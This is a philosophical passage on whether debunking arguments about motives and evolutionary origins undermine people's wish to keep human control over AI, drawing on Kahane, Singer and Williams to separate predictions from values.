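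The demand for human control includes both predictions and values. "AI will take over unless we stop it" is a prediction, and a motive unrelated to whether it is true can undermine it. "People should govern themselves even if a machine would govern them better" is a value. If a psychologist discovers that a woman holds this value because she wants people to help shape their own history, he has learned what she values, which doesn't show that she is mistaken.

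Some values do depend on predictions. In Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' experiment, people gave up money to choose between shapes themselves, partly because they overestimated how often they guessed right. That part of their wish to choose should disappear once they learn how often they were right, but the rest could reasonably remain.

A critic can still try to debunk a value, but Kahane argues that this assumes objectivism, the view that there are facts about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there are no such facts, a value can't be faulted for failing to match them. Kahane gives the example of Bernard Williams, who rejected objectivism and so had no reason to be impressed by evolutionary arguments against his moral views. The same is true of a person who defends humanity out of loyalty, without claiming that objective facts about value support her.

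Objectivists face a different difficulty. Evolution may explain why people favour their own kind, but it also explains why they think pain is bad and others deserve help. If the explanation discredits the first belief, it threatens the others too, and Singer's case against speciesism depends on them. Singer thinks reasoning takes us beyond these evolved feelings to equal concern for everyone. In reply, Kahane describes a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard, until a friend tells him that his grass is nothing special and he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, the friend's advice doesn't help. Similarly, if the origin of our concern for relatives discredits it, extending that concern to every mind in the galaxy can't justify it.

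Learning about a motive can still change what someone wants. A man might realise that he opposes rule by machines only because metal faces disgust him, decide that he doesn't want disgust to settle such a large question, and give up his opposition. If he found instead that he opposed it because he loves the quarrelsome way people run their own affairs, he would probably continue to.
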